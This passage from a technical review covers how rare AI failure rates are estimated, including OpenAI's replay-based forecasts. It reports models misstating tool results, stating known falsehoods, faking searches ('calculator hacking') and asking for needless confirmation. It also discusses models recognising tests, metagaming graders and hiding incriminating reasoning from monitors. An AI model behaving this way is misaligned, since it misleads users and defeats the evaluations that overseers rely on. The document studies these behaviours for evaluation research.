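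They test an altered model on about 1,000 samples and make two estimates from the same failures. One is the usual reweighted estimate. For their main estimate, they measure how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes with the strength of the alteration, then extend a straight line back to the unaltered model. Like fitting the tail of a score, this assumes the shape of a curve, in this case that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line as the alteration gets weaker. The straight-line estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count for 37 of 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000.

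Twelve of these rates came from longer programs, which could fail in several ways. For each, Reichherzer and colleagues checked what share of the original model's failing programs also appeared among the altered model's failures. When the share was at least 90%, reweighting was accurate to within a factor of about 1.6. When it was zero, one reweighted estimate was nearly 80 times too low and another was 11 times too high. The upper end of the low estimate's 95% interval was still 50 times too low, because resampling the observed failures cannot produce a kind of failure that isn't among them.

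The straight line was much more accurate in those two cases, with errors of less than a third. But in other cases its estimates were eight times too low and five times too high. If the two estimates disagree sharply, the developer has reason to suspect a missed failure. Measuring the share directly would require a collection of failures from the original model, which the developer lacks.

### Errors in recognising failures

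Importance sampling estimates how often a grader would flag the original model's outputs, so it cannot correct the grader's mistakes. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, compared an automated grader with a human on 200 responses, and the grader caught 76% of the failures the human marked. If a grader missed a random quarter of all failures, the estimated rate would be a quarter too low, which is a small error compared with the others in this section. Always missing one common kind of failure would be far worse, because no number of samples would reveal it.

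False alarms raise the estimated failure rate, by an amount that varies widely with the weight of the flagged episode. For model A in the invented example, a harmless episode has a weight of about 1.33, while a real failure has a weight of 0.00004. A single false alarm among 100 episodes would raise the estimate to more than 1%, over a thousand times the true rate. A developer should therefore inspect any flagged episode with an unusually large weight.

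Most of the tests above could not reveal such grading errors. Angell and colleagues used the same automated grader for their estimates and for the ordinary samples they compared them with, so any error would affect both. Grading errors don't arise for the token events, because a program can check whether a word is present.

### What would change with long agent episodes

None of these language-model tests involved an agent that uses tools over a long episode.

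| Work | Outputs tested | Lowest rate checked | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Single replies from five open models | About 10^-4 | Model weights |
| Yang and colleagues | 10 to 50 tokens from two small models | About 10^-9 | Model weights |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Short programs from one 8-billion-parameter model | A few in 100,000 | Token probabilities from two versions |
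| Wang and colleagues | Digit images and chatbot replies | 0.4% for images, about 10^-4 for replies after scaling | Internal states of a classifier or grader |
| Dorman and colleagues | 100-token stories from a very small model | About 10^-5, in the test by Yang and colleagues | Outputs only |

Unlike the company that owns an agent, an outside auditor often cannot use the agent's weights. The auditor could still use a random walk like the one Dorman and colleagues describe if the agent's interface can resume an unfinished output.

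The weight can be calculated even if nobody can calculate the chance of each reply from a user or tool. That chance is part of the episode's probability, but given the same history, it is the same whether the original or the altered model is running, so it cancels. Angell and colleagues write out the formula for conversations with a simulated user but do not test it. The estimate would still be only as realistic as the simulated user.

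Length is a more serious problem. If the ratios varied as in the earlier example over 10,000 tokens, the logarithm of the weight would have a standard deviation of 10, and about 10^43 times as many samples would be needed. Real weights may vary less. Yang and colleagues restrained the altered model during training, and its accuracy remained stable as outputs grew from 10 to 50 tokens. An altered model that differed from the original only at a few decisive moments would do better still, because every other token would contribute a ratio of exactly 1. But the developer would have to know which moments those were, and a failure that began anywhere else would remain as rare as before.

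## Simulated deployments compared with real use

Most estimates so far describe how often a model fails in a simulator or on a chosen set of inputs. If the simulator differs from real use, even a perfect estimate of that rate can be wrong after release. In June 2026, OpenAI published a study that forecast how often its new models would misbehave and then checked the forecasts against real conversations. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but the worst one for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21, apparently because the simulated environment did not match the real one. With this kind of mismatch, synthetic likelihood can give a wrong estimate with a narrow uncertainty range. Robust versions make the parameter estimates less sensitive to the mismatch and show which statistics the simulator cannot match, but they do not correct the failure rate.

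### Replaying past conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the following procedure:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Have another model grade the response for each kind of misbehaviour.
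4. Use the share of flagged responses as the forecast.
5. After release, grade the new model's real responses in the same way and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, it covered 20 categories of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool results. The researchers registered their forecasts before the release. They then improved the simulator and registered new forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Their forecasts for two earlier releases were retrospective.

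Each episode is a single response, so the simulation cannot show failures that develop over several turns. Simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments. The same graders scored both the simulated and the real responses, so a kind of failure that they always miss would not show up as a forecasting error.

### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the largest errors roughly ten times larger. On a logarithmic scale, the forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91. The correlation is high partly because some categories are always far more common than others. After the release of GPT-5.4, the real rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 responses, so even a forecast made without information about the new model would have correlated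 strongly with them.

The simulation was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the usual tests in 7. But a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change a lot, so the results for all 27 cases, including the small changes, matter too. The simulation was right in 20 of these and the usual tests in 16.

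It takes much less work to forecast that every behaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model. The main registered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat this forecast for GPT-5.4, and the data did not support it. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The result had looked more favourable (p = 0.20) until the researchers found that they had copied one of the previous rates incorrectly.

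The table shows the three categories in which the simulation improved most on the previous rate, followed by the three in which it compared worst with that rate. All figures are per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | Simulated forecast | Previous model's rate | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 |
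| Hateful content | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts it has reason to think false | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Hiding uncertainty | 339.0 | 244.0 | 246.8 |

The simulation helped most where behaviour had changed. Its estimate was closer to the real rate than the previous rate was in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Simulation can also reveal problems that have no previous rate. In calculator hacking, the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of simulated responses would have found it before release. However, this is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

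None of these results concern very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one message in 200,000. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. If failures are independent, the chance is 9.5%. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting the estimate for this, as importance sampling does. This would still miss a failure that depends on a new ability of the model if nothing in the old conversations prompts the model to use that ability.

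### Where the errors came from

The forecast was 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. Chance cannot explain this difference. If the simulator produced these failures independently and at the real rate, the probability of two or fewer cases in 100,000 responses would be less than one in a trillion.

Williams and colleagues traced the errors by running GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversations, one from users of the previous model, GPT-5.2, and one from GPT-5.4's own users. On its own users' conversations, the simulated GPT-5.4 should misbehave as often as the real one, so any difference comes from the simulated environment. A difference between the two simulated runs comes from the change in conversations. The total error is the product of the two:

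forecast / real rate = (simulated rate on old conversations / simulated rate on new conversations) × (simulated rate on new conversations / real rate).

With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8. Simulating more conversations would not have reduced that factor. At a rate of 35 per 100,000, going from 100,000 responses to a million only lowers the sampling error from 17% to 5%.

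The researchers suspect that the main cause was running the simulated model on different software from the system that served real users, which they say they have since fixed. The change in conversations may be harder to fix, because people's use of a model keeps changing. Rates often varied more from week to week within a release than from one release to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the model's instructions may explain some of this. The most recent conversations are therefore probably the best to replay.

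Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. An outside auditor could therefore make rough forecasts for common misbehaviour without access to private logs.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

An agent that edits files and calls tools is harder to replay, because the result of each action depends on the state of systems outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased agent act on the real systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used GPT-5.4 to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 episodes of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent.

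The model that simulated the tools could look up the record of the original episode, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and a database of past tool calls and results. It also had read-only access to network services. Another model then saw a real and a simulated version of the same episode and had to pick the real one. If it could not tell them apart, it would choose the simulated version 50% of the time. It did so 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when the simulator had all of them.

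This is good evidence that the typical simulated episode is realistic, but weak evidence that unusual ones are. If one simulated episode in 1,000 were obviously fake and the rest were perfect, the figure would fall only from 50% to 49.95%. The record of the original episode also helps less when the new agent does something the old one did not, which may well be how a new kind of failure begins.

The researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's episodes with GPT-5.4 itself, and the rates of misbehaviour roughly matched those in real use. They used the same method to forecast the rates for its successor, GPT-5.5, but report no check of those forecasts against its later behaviour. The replay test therefore supports the simulated environment, at least for an agent whose original episodes the simulator can look up, but does not show that the method can forecast a new agent's failure rate.

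OpenAI has kept using the method. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a comparison can be more accurate than either model's estimated rate, because an environment error that affects both models equally cancels out. OpenAI cautions that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside users, so the result is mainly evidence about use within the company.

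### When no setting of the simulator fits

The guarantee for the parameters requires the simulator to match the real long-run summaries at some setting θ. Frazier and Drovandi call the simulator and the summaries compatible if it can. With b(θ) again standing for the long-run simulated summaries, and b₀ for the real ones, compatibility means that

inf ‖b(θ) − b₀‖ = 0,

where the left-hand side is the smallest distance that any θ can achieve.

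A single incompatible summary can badly distort the estimate of a parameter, even if that summary carries no information about the parameter. In one experiment, the model assumes that 100 values come from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and standard deviation 1, but a fifth of them actually come from a wider distribution with the same mean. The summaries are the sample mean and the sample variance. The sample mean contains all the information about θ that the model can use, so the variance adds none.

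Suppose, however, that the real values have a standard deviation of 2 and therefore a variance of 4. The simulated variances average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.14, so the real variance is 21 standard deviations away at every θ. The estimated likelihood is extremely noisy at that distance. The random walk accepted only 0.02% of its proposals, and its 95% intervals contained the true mean in only 52% of the data sets. When the model was correct, these figures were 69% and 100%.

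More replicates would reduce that noise, but the posterior can be misleading even without noise. Frazier, Nott and Drovandi (2021), in *Synthetic likelihood in misspecified models*, show this with a model in which each value in a series is a random shock plus θ times the previous shock. The summaries are the variance of the series and the covariance between neighbouring values, which approach 1 + θ² and θ as the series gets longer. In the real series, neighbouring values have no covariance and the variance is below 1, which the model cannot produce. The closest match is θ = 0, yet as the data set grows, the posterior can split into two peaks, one on each side of zero, with very little probability at zero.

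This happens because synthetic likelihood measures distance relative to the simulations' spread. Suppose the real variance is 0.1. At θ = 0, the simulated summaries approach (1, 0), which is 0.90 away from the real ones. At θ = 0.5, they approach (1.25, 0.5), which is 1.25 away. But simulations at θ = 0.5 vary more, and their two summaries tend to rise and fall together, so the larger distance reduces the likelihood less. The synthetic likelihood is about 5 times higher at θ = 0.5 than at θ = 0 with 100 values, and about 45 million times higher with 1,000 values.

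The shape of the posterior also depends on how wrong the model is. With a real variance of 0.99, the posterior has a single peak. At 0.50 it has a flat top, at 0.25 and 0.10 it has two peaks, and at 0.01 it concentrates at the ends of the allowed range. With approximate Bayesian computation and an ordinary distance measure, the posterior would concentrate near θ = 0 in all these cases.

Statisticians often raise an unreliable likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, which widens the posterior. Frazier and colleagues prove that this does not move the peaks. They also expect no improvement from replacing the normal curve with a more flexible one, such as the smoothed histograms of An and colleagues, because the simulator still cannot produce the summaries of the real data. Even a posterior with only one peak generally has the wrong width.

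Tomaselli and colleagues describe a similar problem with confidence sets. The usual method tests every θ and keeps those it does not reject. If the simulator is wrong, every θ is false, so the set is no longer guaranteed to contain the true value 95% of the time.

### Letting individual summaries miss

Frazier and Drovandi make the method robust by giving each summary an extra parameter, γ. For a summary with simulated mean μ and standard deviation σ, one version replaces the mean with μ + σγ, and the other replaces the variance σ² with σ²(1 + γ²). The prior for γ favours values near zero, so a summary that the simulator can match stays nearly unchanged. If the simulator cannot match a summary, that summary's γ moves away from the prior, so the user can also see which summaries are the problem.

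The mean and variance versions of the robust method both worked well when the simulator was wrong. In the experiment with 100 normal values, their intervals contained the true mean in every data set, and the variance version accepted 42% of its proposals. On 50 short series from the moving-average example, with a third summary added, the typical error in θ was 0.306 for the standard method, 0.076 for the mean version and 0.006 for the variance version. When the simulator was right, both versions gave posteriors close to the standard one and only slightly wider.

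They also tried the method on the real movements of the 66 toads. Of 48 summaries, it identified three or four that the model could not match. The clearest mismatch was in the number of times a toad was back at its starting place a day later, which was 234 in the real data, while the fitted model gave a 95% range of 262 to 346. The standard method still got stuck with 2,000 replicates per step, while the robust versions ran smoothly with 500.

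The robust versions still assume that the summaries are roughly normal. Frazier and Drovandi warn that a heavy-tailed summary may shift its γ even if the simulator is correct. A developer who used the largest severity score in each batch as a summary could therefore get a false alarm. No theorem yet describes how these versions behave when the simulator is wrong. Frazier and colleagues propose an alternative that has such a theorem. It uses the same covariance matrix at every θ, so the posterior concentrates on the closest match in ordinary distance. It then corrects the posterior's width.

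### A thought experiment with calculator hacking

OpenAI's study did not use synthetic likelihood. The following thought experiment takes its two rates for calculator hacking and invents everything else.

Suppose a developer does not know how often users ask for arithmetic. Let θ be the true share of such requests divided by the developer's initial guess, and suppose the guess was right, so θ = 1. In 100,000 responses, the simulator produces an average of 1,000θ arithmetic requests and 1.7θ cases of calculator hacking. Each count's variance equals its mean. The real data contain 1,000 arithmetic requests and 35 cases of calculator hacking. The simulator's only flaw is that its browser tool behaves differently from the real one.

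If every θ was equally plausible beforehand, standard synthetic likelihood gives a posterior centred on 1.31, with a 95% interval from 1.24 to 1.38. The developer would conclude that arithmetic requests are 31% more common than they really are. Raising θ brings the simulated number of hacking cases slightly closer to 35 and makes it more variable, which increases the synthetic likelihood more than the worse match to the number of requests reduces it. The simulated failure rate hardly improves, since at θ = 1.31 the simulator produces 2.2 cases per 100,000, which is still 16 times too low.

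The robust version that adjusts the variance would estimate θ at about 1.01. It would also inflate the standard deviation of the hacking count nearly sevenfold, a clear sign that the simulator cannot reproduce that count. But the simulator's rate would still be about 1.7 per 100,000, because the method does not fix the browser tool.

The developer gets this warning only because calculator hacking is common enough to appear in the data. If the number of requests were the only summary, the simulator would be compatible and θ would be correct, but the estimated failure rate would be just as wrong. The developer would also get no warning about a failure too rare to appear in the logs. The developer can look for such problems before release by replaying the old model's conversations with the old model and comparing as many common behaviours as possible. A mismatch would be a reason to distrust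 the simulator, but a good match would not show that it produces rare failures at the right rate.

### Models that recognise tests

A simulated deployment can also mislead if the model recognizes the simulation and behaves better as a result. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of this in GPT-5.2. They had a separate copy of the model guess whether each conversation was a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested, and for metagaming, which means reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the work.

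| Measure | Real use | Simulated deployment | Purpose-built alignment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels the conversation a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | about 100% |
| Reasoning mentions being tested | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| Reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62% to 76% |

Replayed conversations are much harder to recognise than purpose-built tests. But these results are averages over mostly ordinary conversations, and the few in which a serious failure is possible could be easier to recognise. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises a random 5% of simulated episodes, the estimated failure rate will be only 5% too low. If it recognises every episode in which it could do serious damage, the estimate will be zero, however many episodes the developer runs.

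The episodes that matter most for the failure rate may be among those in which the model most suspects a test. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* asked which situations make the model suspicious. A reply pointed to tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last looked at it, and said that this happens in both real and simulated use. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures also often lead to misbehaviour.

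Newer models may be harder to test. Forkast reported that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of its samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. This figure cannot be compared with the rates for replayed conversations, so it does not show that Astra would recognise a simulated deployment. OpenAI lists test awareness as a limit of its evidence on Astra, and cautions that a test without failures does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere.

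The same system card reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI's graders read an agent's reasoning to decide whether it misbehaved in a simulated Codex task. Some of the 53% drop in flags could therefore be due to the graders missing more misbehaviour.
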